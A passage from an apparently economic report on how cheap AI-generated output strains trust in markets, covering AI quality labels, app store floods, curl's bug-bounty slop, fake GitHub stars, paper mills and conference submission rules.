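| 60% | 67% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 23.8 coins |
| 90% | 25% | 6.8 | 10.1 | 8.0 coins (not significant) |

The labels mattered most for the decision to use AI at all when 60% of the systems were lemons, because a random system was then worth less than the 16.5 coins expected from a person's own judgement, while a system with a high label was worth more. With 90% lemons, even a high label left the expected payoff well below 16.5 coins, so participants would have done best to ignore the AI systems altogether. As these payoffs would suggest, that group showed no significant gain. Participants in the groups with 90%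 lemons and incomplete information still handed over about a third of their decisions.

In all three markets, labels made people less likely to choose a lemon. The labels didn't significantly change how often people used AI, so the gains came from choosing better systems. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants knew the share of lemons. If they didn't, they had to estimate it from experience before they could judge how informative a high label was.

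The experiment fixed the share of lemons with a high label at one third, but easy gaming would raise it. Suppose that six of every ten systems were lemons, and that four of those six had the high label instead of two. A system with a high label would then be good only half the time and earn 15.75 coins on average, slightly less than a person would earn by relying on their own judgement. A label can thus become useless to buyers while it still contains some information.

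Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people full information in a market with 90% lemons. These participants could identify the one good system every time, yet they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. On average, they earned about 147 coins less than the roughly 810 they would have earned by handing over every decision. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment didn't test them. Weak sales of a good AI product may therefore have causes other than hidden quality, and better information alone might not increase sales.

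### How close are these markets to the sale of AI systems?

Sellers produce both cover letters and benchmark scores, buyers can't easily check either, and AI has made both much easier to improve. But a freelance job is usually a single purchase worth around $100, too small to justify much investigation. A company choosing an AI system may use it for months and can often test it first. It also has far fewer serious candidates to compare than the 50 or 60 applicants for a typical freelance job.

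AI customers do seem to experiment. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. A growing share of firms had used more than one model, but most concentrated their use on a single one. The researchers read this as a sign that firms try several models before settling. If so, firms have a source of information that Freelancer's employers lacked, at least about qualities that show up during a trial.

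Buyers can also switch quickly where the technical obstacles are small. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, which customers can't download, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled 23%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same group of models, but the drop is very large. Two facts suggest that this move towards cheaper products isn't the start of a lemons market. The leading laboratories' usage was still growing in absolute terms, and customers had an ordinary reason to switch, because the open models of 2025 reached about 90% of closed models' performance at roughly a sixth of the price or less.

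The laboratory market had fixed prices and no real sellers, but it also differed from real markets in other ways. Its lemons did worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, and a real product that bad would soon be exposed. Participants also faced a new set of systems after every decision, so they couldn't stay with one that had worked well for them. All the systems cost the same, so participants couldn't use price to judge quality. Prices for AI models vary widely, and Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence.

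Equal prices are more realistic for companies that host the same open model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared such hosts and found almost no correlation between price and accuracy (0.05). More expensive hosts responded faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between price and delay. Customers therefore pay more for speed, but hosts don't seem able to charge extra for greater accuracy.

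## What has happened in app stores and open-source software?

AI has roughly doubled the number of new apps reaching Apple's App Store, but people download hardly any more apps. Most of the extra apps go unnoticed while established ones keep selling, so the store looks crowded but not close to collapse. Open-source projects have weaker defences because volunteers do most of the checking. One of the best known, curl, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed its maintainers.

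### Twice as many new apps

Much of the growth comes from "vibe coding", describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect* cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that developers published 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) gives about 560,000 for the first half of the year, double the number in the same months of 2025. That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, so growth was still accelerating. Sensor Tower counted about 420,000 new apps in all of 2022, the lowest year, and 890,000 in 2016, the highest.

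Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the number of new App Store releases in 2025 at 557,000, up 24%, while Sensor Tower puts it at about 600,000, up 30%. Press reports often call these apps "submissions", but far more apps are submitted than published, since Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new ones in 2025.

Downloads grew by 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2% in the first half of 2026. *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (Mobilegamer.biz, November 2026) quoted Apple's finance chief as saying that App Store performance from July to September was "similar to the prior year". He blamed weak mobile gaming and changes to Apple's business model in some countries, so the flat result provides little evidence about whether customers trust new apps.

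### Most of the extra apps have almost no users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked how much use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and in the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions. They couldn't see downloads in Apple's store, so they counted ratings there.

| Store | New apps per month before the surge | New apps per month in 2026 | Total early use of new apps | Share of new apps with almost no audience |
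|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 | Flat | Up from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 | About 60,000 | Flat | Up slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before | Up from 18% to 31% |

"Almost no audience" means fewer than 10 ratings in Apple's store, and fewer than 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 in Chrome's store.

In Apple's store, the share of new apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* cites Sensor Tower figures showing 56% more new apps in December 2025 than a year earlier. For every 100 new apps a year earlier, there were now 156, but the number that reached 10 ratings rose only from 21 to about 22. These percentages come from two different datasets, but they suggest that nearly all of the increase came from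 apps with fewer than 10 ratings.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have done little for consumers. Total use would have risen if the apps had included big hits or many small successes. More of them should have reached at least a modest audience if they had suited some people better than the existing apps. That last inference is the weakest, because few users leave ratings, and an app with several hundred satisfied users might not collect ten. The data also cover barely a year of the newest coding tools.

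The study can't show whether the unseen apps are bad or whether people never come across them, because congestion could produce the same figures as low quality.

### Why junk need not drive out good apps

Unlike Akerlof's car buyers, app store users can tell many of the products apart. The arrival of 50,000 unknown apps last month doesn't take customers away from a bank's app or a game with five years of players. Rankings keep most of those apps out of sight, many apps cost nothing to try, and a customer who pays for a bad one can ask Apple for a refund. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's app review, told The New York Times that the store has no shelf space to fill, so apps that people use once needn't be a problem.

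Good new apps are worse off because they look like the junk around them. But the lemons model predicts that good sellers leave only when they can't cover their costs, and AI has cut those costs too. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer who had never made a mobile app. He spent seven weeks on a news reader that earned about $500, then about a week on a scrapbooking app that earned about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads. That $3,000 may be plenty for a week's work, but a studio that had spent six months on either app would have lost money.

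Counts of apps and downloads can't show whether capable developers have stopped releasing new apps, because a hundred hobbyists can replace one professional studio without the total falling.

### What Apple catches

Apple checks every app and update before it appears in the App Store. It takes up to 30% of what customers spend inside apps, so it has a reason to keep them willing to spend. Apple (2025) and Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) give its figures for the last two full years.

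| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed, including updates | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected | 1.9 million | 2 million |
| Rejected as spam, copies or misleading | 320,000 | 371,000 |
| Ratings and reviews processed | 1.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Fraudulent ratings and reviews removed or blocked | 143 million | 195 million |

Spam, copies and misleading apps made up about 4% of submissions in both years. If AI had mainly added junk of the kinds Apple recognises, that share should have risen. But the figure counts only apps that Apple caught, and most of the surge came after the end of 2025.

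Google, by contrast, said it blocked fewer rule-breaking apps from Google Play in 2025 (1.75 million) than in 2024 (2.36 million). It says tougher entry checks put off bad developers, but the drop could also mean that more bad apps got through.

Some bad apps get past Apple's review. According to DigitalToday, the rewards app Freecash stayed in the top five for months before Apple removed it for breaking the rules, and a fake version of the cryptocurrency app Ledger Live took $9.5 million from victims. In these cases, the ranking and the review process probably did harm by making bad apps look safe.

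A review also covers only the version that Apple sees. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that first appeared to be something harmless, such as a calculator or a puzzle, and were then changed to commit fraud. The same concern lies behind its dispute with vibe-coding tools in the App Store. Apple's rules forbid an app to download code that changes what it does, and these tools generate new code on demand. The Next Web reports that Apple blocked updates to several of them and removed one, called Anything, on March 30, 2026. Critics accuse Apple of protecting its commission, and it does have that interest, but Apple can't determine from a review before release what an app will do after its code changes.

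### The dispute over review delays

Developers have complained all year that Apple takes too long to review apps. Apple denied this in April (9to5Mac, *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*), July (The Star) and October (Mobilegamer.biz, *App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). Tsai (2026), a software developer and blogger, keeps a running list that includes many of the complaints.

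| 2026 | Apple's figures | Developers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Over 200,000 submissions a week, 1.5 days on average, 90% done within 48 hours | Waits of 7 to 30 days or more |
| July and August | 90% done within 48 hours | Six days or more, even for updates |
| October | 378,000 submissions a week, 1.5 days on average, 14 hours for minor updates | Several weeks for some new apps |

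Some developers have reported longer waits. *First iOS release stuck in “Waiting for Review” since July 21, 2026* (2026), a post on Apple's forum, reports that an app had waited nearly 12 days without a reviewer opening it, and that its developer had heard nothing from Apple's support staff. One game studio told Mobilegamer.biz in October that five of its apps had been waiting for more than a week, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours.

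Both sides could be right. If nine in ten submissions took 20 hours on average and the rest took seven and a half days, the overall average would be exactly 1.5 days, but at October's volume nearly 38,000 submissions a week would take the longer time. The average doesn't show how common long waits are, and neither do the complaints, because developers whose apps are reviewed quickly have no reason to post about it.

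Apple now handles more than twice as many app submissions a week as it averaged in 2025, and much of the resulting delay seems to fall on new apps. Apple says it now reviews updates to existing apps first, relies more on automation, and takes longer to review some new apps because they need extra scrutiny. A mid-sized studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz that it had noticed no change.

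The technology writer Lex Friedman, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, argues that review delays honest developers but doesn't stop determined fraudsters, who can pass it and then change the app from a server. Friedman wants a faster route for developers with a good record, which would free reviewers to look for scams. That would help established developers most, as Apple's current priorities already do. Shoemaker expects Apple to start charging frequent submitters instead.

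### Bought reviews

A newcomer that gets past the gatekeeper still needs ratings, and some sellers buy them. The best evidence on the effects of bought reviews comes from Amazon before generative AI. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio watched private Facebook groups where sellers recruited shoppers to buy a product and praise it in return for a refund, then followed those products on Amazon (*The Market for Fake Reviews*, 2022).

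Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. When they stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. The researchers concluded that the sellers using fake reviews mostly had poor products, which makes fake reviews a lemons problem and not just another form of advertising. Disappointed customers eventually exposed these products, but only after paying for them.

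AI removes the work of writing a review, but the main expense in that scheme was the product the seller had to give away each time to get a review from a real customer's account. Someone who wants to post thousands of reviews in an app store likewise needs thousands of accounts that look real. Much of the contest between fake reviewers and app stores is therefore over creating accounts, and Apple says it stopped 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create them in 2025.

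By Apple's count, fraudulent ratings and reviews rose from about 12% of the total in 2024 to 15% in 2025. Better detection could explain some of the increase, and Apple doesn't separate reviews written by AI from those written by people or simple bots.

### More code for the same reviewers

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and strangers can propose improvements to it. A maintainer has to read each proposal, called a pull request, before accepting it. No company collects a commission that could pay for reviewers.

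Demirer and colleagues also studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. They compared people who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, but finished releases rose to only 1.3 times theirs.

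The researchers think human work, such as reviewing and testing, slows the later stages. If so, a large volume of proposed code takes up maintainers' time whether or not the code is good. But not all of the growth is a burden, because the number of pull requests that maintainers accepted across public GitHub projects has also risen well above its earlier trend since the start of 2025.

### Bought stars on GitHub

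GitHub users can give a project a star, and programmers and investors often take a high star count as a sign of quality. Stars cost nothing to give, and people sell them in bulk.

Hao He and colleagues measured this trade in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*. They used a program called StarScout to search records of public activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that starred a project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at nearly the same time. After filtering out projects where the pattern could easily be innocent, they were left with about six million suspected fake stars. The trade surged in 2024, and in July of that year about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

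These are suspicions based on behaviour, and a careful seller with lifelike accounts would escape both tests. Most of the projects were short-lived traps that offered things like pirated programs or game cheats and contained malware, rather than ordinary software trying to look better than its rivals. Their owners needed to fool people for only a few days.

Among projects that lasted longer, fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months, and much less strongly than real stars did. After that, projects with more fake stars gained fewer real ones. Real stars are only a stand-in for real users, and the study can't prove that the purchases caused the later decline. Still, buying stars looks like a poor investment for anyone hoping to build a lasting project. Programmers can read the code and try it, so a false signal about a tool's usefulness doesn't last long.

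### curl and the AI-written bug reports

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and billions of devices contain it. From 2019, the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. A report of this kind is a technical claim for sale.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI "slop", meaning text that sounded expert but described no real problem. About 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from above 15% in earlier years.

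Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Even the low end amounts to nearly two hours of skilled work per report. At that rate, the team spends about 12 hours per real flaw reported when 15% of reports are genuine, and about 35 hours when 5% are.

The costs and rewards are very different for someone submitting bug reports. Suppose a bounty is $500 and an AI-written report has a 1% chance of earning it. Each report is worth $5 to the sender on average and costs a few cents to produce, so it pays to send as many as possible, whether or not the sender knows that a report is false.

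Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026. By then, he wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, the program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. The curl team still accepted reports but threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time.

The reports then improved quickly. By April, Stenberg was describing a flood of security reports with much less slop. Many were very good, most were made with AI, and he was spending hours a day on them.

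Better models probably explain part of the improvement, although ending the bounty had also removed the incentive to submit a bad report in the hope of being paid. In autumn 2025, while curl was still paying, the security researcher Joshua Rogers had already used AI tools to produce a long list of possible faults in curl, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. Rogers knew how to judge the tools' output, but many of the people sending slop apparently did not. This skill should matter less as models get better at checking their own findings.

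The lemons problem at curl eased within months as the share of worthless reports fell. Congestion remained a problem because the workload did not fall. An accurate report takes longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to repair the flaw.

### Admission by vouching

Other projects have started to vet contributors before considering their work. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch and adopted it for Ghostty, the terminal program he created. Someone the project already trusts has to vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer can contribute. Maintainers can also denounce people who behave badly, and projects can rely on one another's lists.

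Vouching saves time because a maintainer decides once whether to trust a person instead of deciding again for every pull request. It also makes fake contributions harder, since AI can write a convincing patch in minutes but can't so easily supply an acquaintance inside the project. But people who can fix a bug properly and know nobody in the project must now introduce themselves and wait, and some of them won't bother.

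## What has happened in academic publishing?

Academic journals and conferences were vetting strangers' work long before open-source projects were, and AI is overloading them too. Polished writing and long publication lists have become weaker evidence of good research. But researchers are still submitting papers, and two leading computer science conferences received two to three times as many for 2027 as for 2026. The publisher Hindawi came closest to a collapse, but fake papers were flooding its journals before AI made text easy to produce.

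### What a paper is evidence of

A published paper suggests that its authors worked hard, that they understand the result and that reviewers have checked it. The writing used to be good evidence of effort and understanding, because few people could produce 20 coherent pages about an experiment or a proof without doing most of the work themselves.

*What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman, who thinks AI has made it easy to generate a plausible paper without doing any research. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) argues that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks.

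Peer review is harder to imitate, but reviewers have little time and have always relied partly on the quality of a paper's writing to decide how closely to read it. If writing quality no longer helps them decide, they have to read more papers closely or find another shortcut.

### More papers, and a sign that reversed

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online usually before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They treated an author as an AI user from the first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones, then compared that author's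 output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

Authors whom a detector of AI-written text identified as having started using AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. AI may not have caused all of the increase. An author who is already writing more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one, which could exaggerate the effect. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily, which could understate the effect.

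The same study tested whether sophisticated writing still indicates good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern also appeared in 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

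Signalling theory predicts that complex prose would stop helping reviewers judge papers once everyone could produce it, just as tailored letters stopped predicting job offers on Freelancer. It doesn't predict a reversal. Perhaps authors with weak results leave more of the writing to AI. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding machine-written, in which case the reversal partly reflects their tastes. Either way, reviewers who could reliably recognise AI text would still learn something from its complexity, while those who can't recognise it don't know whether complexity is a good or bad sign in a given paper.

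The data end before AI models could do much of the research as well as the writing, so the increase in output is probably larger now.

### Papers for sale

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake or very poor papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. The customers usually know what they are buying. The papers mislead employers who count publications, and any reader who relies on the results.

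Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined specialists' lists of 32,786 papers suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of these papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 years. If both rates continued for six years, the suspected papers' share of the total would grow about twelvefold. The researchers acknowledge that some of the apparent growth may come from specialists searching harder, but most experts think the majority of fake papers remain undetected.

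Paper mills can corrupt peer review as well as writing. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious records at the journal PLOS ONE, about one in 400 of its editors. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of those it later retracted. More than half of them had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.

Indexes are supposed to protect readers from such journals. Web of Science and Scopus, the two best known, list journals that meet their standards, and many universities give credit only for papers in listed journals. An index can delist a journal, but Richardson and colleagues describe how one business, ARDA, got around this. ARDA's website named journals where it could guarantee publication. Scopus later delisted a third of the Scopus journals that ARDA had named in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. ARDA dropped a group of delisted journals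 and added new ones, and its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024.

Most of this fraud predates cheap AI text. In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, Reese Richardson warns that a system that can't handle existing fraud isn't ready for generative AI. AI will make fake papers cheaper to write. But a mill that guarantees publication also needs cooperative editors, and AI doesn't make them cheaper. Similarly, AI doesn't supply the real customer accounts that sellers of fake reviews need.

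### How Hindawi lost its name

Hindawi published about 250 open-access journals, which are free to read and usually charge authors a fee. The American publisher Wiley bought the company in 2021 for almost $300 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* (2023). Hindawi had a serious fraud problem by then. *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, a fiercely critical blog post, says that guest editors began accepting thousands of nonsensical papers in 2020 and that Wiley noticed only in August 2022.

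Wiley announced 500 retractions that September and suspended special issues, which are themed collections run by guest editors. The three-month suspension cost Wiley $9 million. In March 2023, Web of Science delisted 19 Hindawi journals. Those 19 had published half of Hindawi's papers in 2022, according to a calculation in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Of Special Issues and Journal Purges* (2023).

Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023) reports that Hindawi's revenue from August to October 2023 was $18 million lower than a year earlier, and that Wiley expected to lose $35 million to $40 million over the full financial year. Wiley decided to drop the Hindawi name and merge the roughly 200 remaining journals into its own list of 2,000. UKSG (2024), a library and publishing association, noted that in May 2024 Wiley was closing 19 former Hindawi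 journals and had retracted more than 11,300 papers in two years. Wiley attributed the closures partly to low submission numbers.

Hindawi lost authors, revenue and its brand, but the order of events doesn't fit Akerlof's model, in which good sellers leave first. Hindawi grew rapidly while its quality was falling, and submissions to the delisted journals fell only after Web of Science had removed them. What the journals mainly lost was the listing that made employers count their papers. Paper mills and honest authors were both paying for papers that counted, so the mills had as much reason to leave as the honest authors did.

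In the same purge, Web of Science also delisted a journal from a rival publisher, MDPI's International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health. The journal went from about 1,800 papers a month to about 200 by that summer, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reputation and Publication Volume at MDPI and Frontiers* (2023). It could still offer authors quick publication and a high chance of acceptance, but few wanted these without the ranking that came with the index.

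### Did authors leave or move?

Many authors seem to have moved to other journals. *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* (2020) examined an earlier purge, in which Scopus removed many suspect journals, mostly in 2016. The number of papers in Scopus from those journals fell from nearly 40,000 in 2016 to a little over 10,000 in 2017. Authors who had published in them quickly switched to other Scopus journals, some of which may have been equally dubious.

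Delisting can also hurt a publisher's other journals. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, output at the rest of MDPI's journals had fallen by 17% one month after Web of Science delisted the large one. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation, but Journalology's *Industrialised publishing* found that 42 of MDPI's 69 largest journals published fewer articles in 2023 than in 2022. So authors became more wary of the publisher as a whole, though MDPI fared better than Hindawi.

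A journal can recover its standing. Web of Science stopped indexing new papers from Heliyon, a very large journal, in September 2024. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* reports that indexing resumed after the journal reviewed its own papers and retracted more than 650 of them.

All these figures describe what authors did. Readers pay nothing for an open-access paper and can ignore a bad one, so publishers could lose readers' trust without losing much revenue, at least until an indexing service acts against them.

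### Correct results that their authors can't explain

Papers from paper mills are lemons to nearly everyone except the people who buy them. AI has also made another kind of paper common, with a correct result that its authors don't understand.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that a computer had checked the proof but apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

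A mathematician who needs the theorem can use it immediately, so the paper isn't a lemon for them, but one who wants to know why the theorem is true gets less from it. Someone has to work out the ideas and explain them, which is a form of congestion even when the results are right. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI problem-solving event at Caltech, argues that this work falls on mathematicians who are neither paid nor credited for it.

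A correct paper can still be a lemon for a hiring committee. The committee wants someone who will choose good problems, teach students and answer questions, and it used to treat a strong theorem as evidence of those abilities. Suppose 100 people apply for a post and 20 of them are able researchers. Before AI, 60% of the able applicants and 2% of the others have a strong paper. With AI, these figures rise to 90% and 50%.

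| | Able applicants still in contention | Other applicants still in contention | Chance that one of them is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paper, before AI | 12 | 1.6 | 88% |
| Strong paper, with AI | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Strong paper, with AI, and a good interview | 16.2 | 4 | 80% |

The last row assumes that 90% of able applicants and 10% of the others do well in an interview about their paper. The interviews restore most of what the committee has lost, but the committee now has to interview 58 people instead of about 14. The loss doesn't depend on any theorem in the example being false.

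### New rules for submissions

Some gatekeepers have stopped accepting the kinds of papers that are easiest to generate with AI. In November 2025, Fortnow (2025) shared a Nature report that arXiv would no longer accept computer science review articles unless they had already passed peer review. A review article summarises other people's work, so an AI model can write one without a new result.

AI-invented references should be easier to deal with, because a reviewer or a simple program can check whether a cited paper exists. It is less clear how common they are. Kusumegi and colleagues examined only citations they could confirm as real, and according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), members of the team are studying the invented ones separately. A fake reference is good evidence of carelessness, but removing all the fakes doesn't show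 that an author understands the remaining papers.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or the reasons for studying them. The committee expected more mediocre papers and worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

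The committee also predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, up from about 800 in both 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions to STOC. Submissions to ICLR also rose, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, and those to SODA, a conference on algorithms, rose by 50%.

| Rule for STOC 2027 | Committee's main reason | Possible weakness |
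|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Keeps the number of papers manageable | Doesn't limit the number of new authors |
| Reviewers see authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work | Famous names may influence reviewers |
| Submissions are public | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | Exposes authors' rejected papers |
| Authors submit a video explaining the work | Shows whether they understand it | An author can read out a script |

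Under the rules, authors and reviewers may use AI but are expected to disclose it. STOC also requires every listed author to be human and holds the authors responsible for the submission.

The cap didn't keep submissions within the expected range, although there might have been more without it. If three people read each of the 1,665 papers, the 99 committee members will each have about 50 to read or pass on to outside reviewers, compared with about 24 at the old level. The final number of papers may be lower, because videos were due two weeks after the papers and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

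The video is the most interesting rule because it is meant to again demand more effort from authors who don't understand their work than from those who do. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify 20 to 30 minutes, with a human author visible and speaking. Someone who understands a proof can probably record this in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't has to learn the proof or recite an AI-written explanation, and AI may help with the slides. Reciting an explanation doesn't take much effort, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

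STOC calls these rules experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027. The other leading theory conference, FOCS, is still considering what to do. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask researchers about changes to the conference's review process and format, with answers due by early January.

### Hiring by three papers and a blackboard

Universities can question candidates about their work, which a video doesn't allow. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement on hiring from a group of theory faculty. They propose that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the work at a blackboard.

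Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes hiring committees and funding agencies in Europe that already judge applicants on a few selected papers. Further papers add almost nothing to such an application, so candidates have little reason to produce dozens.

But a limit on the number of papers still lets a candidate generate 30 with AI and submit the best three, much as developers on Arena could pick their favourite private version. The proposal therefore depends mainly on the chalk talk, which should expose a candidate who can't explain why a proof works. Each talk takes up several experts' time, so departments can hold them only for a short list of candidates, and they still need some way to draw up that list.

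Fortnow doubts the obvious alternatives. Authors could disclose how they used AI, but some will write misleading disclosures once committees judge people on them. Computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did the work. Recommendation letters could help, but many now seem to be written by AI. Fortnow suggests that AI could read every application thoroughly and even interview candidates, especially those from less familiar universities, about their research, but expects many departments to feel uneasy about this.

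### Who is trusted now?

Authors still want what journals and conferences offer, so trust hasn't fallen everywhere. Submissions to STOC wouldn't have doubled if acceptance no longer meant anything to employers. The MDPI figures show that scandal can spread from one journal to its neighbours, but the researchers who avoided delisted journals looked for indexed ones. Trust now depends more on venues that can enforce standards, authors who put their names to a result, and results that others can check.

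Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can't judge papers by their writing may rely more on the author's reputation and university. They didn't measure whether this has happened, though employers on Freelancer did turn to reputation. Some of the study's evidence suggests the opposite, since researchers who used AI cited slightly newer and less-cited work than before. However, researchers can find and cite a paper without believing it, and citing an unknown author is a smaller commitment than hiring one.

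AI writing tools had been helping outsiders. Researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia increased their output by 43% to 89% after they started using AI, depending on the site. The increase was 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If reviewers now give more weight to whether an author is at a famous university, the researchers in Asia could lose much of what they gained from better English.

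Newcomers also have to choose what to work on before they know what institutions will reward. Huiberts describes junior researchers who wonder whether to join the rush for AI-made proofs, and whether a committee would value a proof they didn't devise. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, doctoral student Harlev (2026) asks institutions to announce now which activities they will reward and to list them in this year's job advertisements. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) likewise objects to treating mathematicians as spectators of AI's effects on their field.

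The effect on newcomers probably depends on how easily others can check their work. An unknown mathematician with a machine-checked proof doesn't need a reputation for people to accept the theorem, and can show understanding in an hour at a blackboard if someone agrees to listen. An unknown biologist's experiment may take months to repeat, and until another laboratory does so, readers have little to judge it by besides the author's record, university and journal.

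## Can reputation keep sellers honest?

Reputation can keep sellers honest if buyers discover bad products fairly quickly and cheating would cost a seller more in future sales than it brings in now. It works less well for products whose faults take years to appear. It also does little for a good seller nobody has heard of, who can't stand out with a high score once scores are easy to fake.

### Why honesty has to pay

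In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler asked what would keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. They assumed that sellers care only about money and that every buyer soon hears when a seller has cheated. Even then, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed the price of good products down to the cost of making them, because a seller who makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave.

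The price of a good product therefore has to stay above its cost. In the tool example, a good tool costs 60 to supply and a bad one costs 10, so a seller saves 50 by passing off a bad tool as a good one. Suppose customers pay each period, find out by the end of it if the tool is bad, and never return if it is. At a price of p, a seller who cheats gives up a profit of p − 60 in every later period. If the interest rate is r per period, that lost profit is worth (p − 60)/r today, so honesty pays if

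(p − 60)/r ≥ 50

At an interest rate of 10%, the price must be at least 65. A vendor with 1,000 customers then makes 5,000 a period. That income is worth 50,000 today, the same amount the vendor would save by cheating every customer once. Klein and Leffler liken the extra 5 to "protection money". Buyers still gain 35 from the tool, and they should distrust a vendor who offers it for 62, because at that price the vendor would do better by cheating.

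This profit attracts rivals, who can't win customers by cutting the price. Klein and Leffler argue that they compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo or an expensive sign. Buyers can therefore learn something from advertising that contains no facts, because a seller who has spent heavily on its name needs repeat sales to recover the money.

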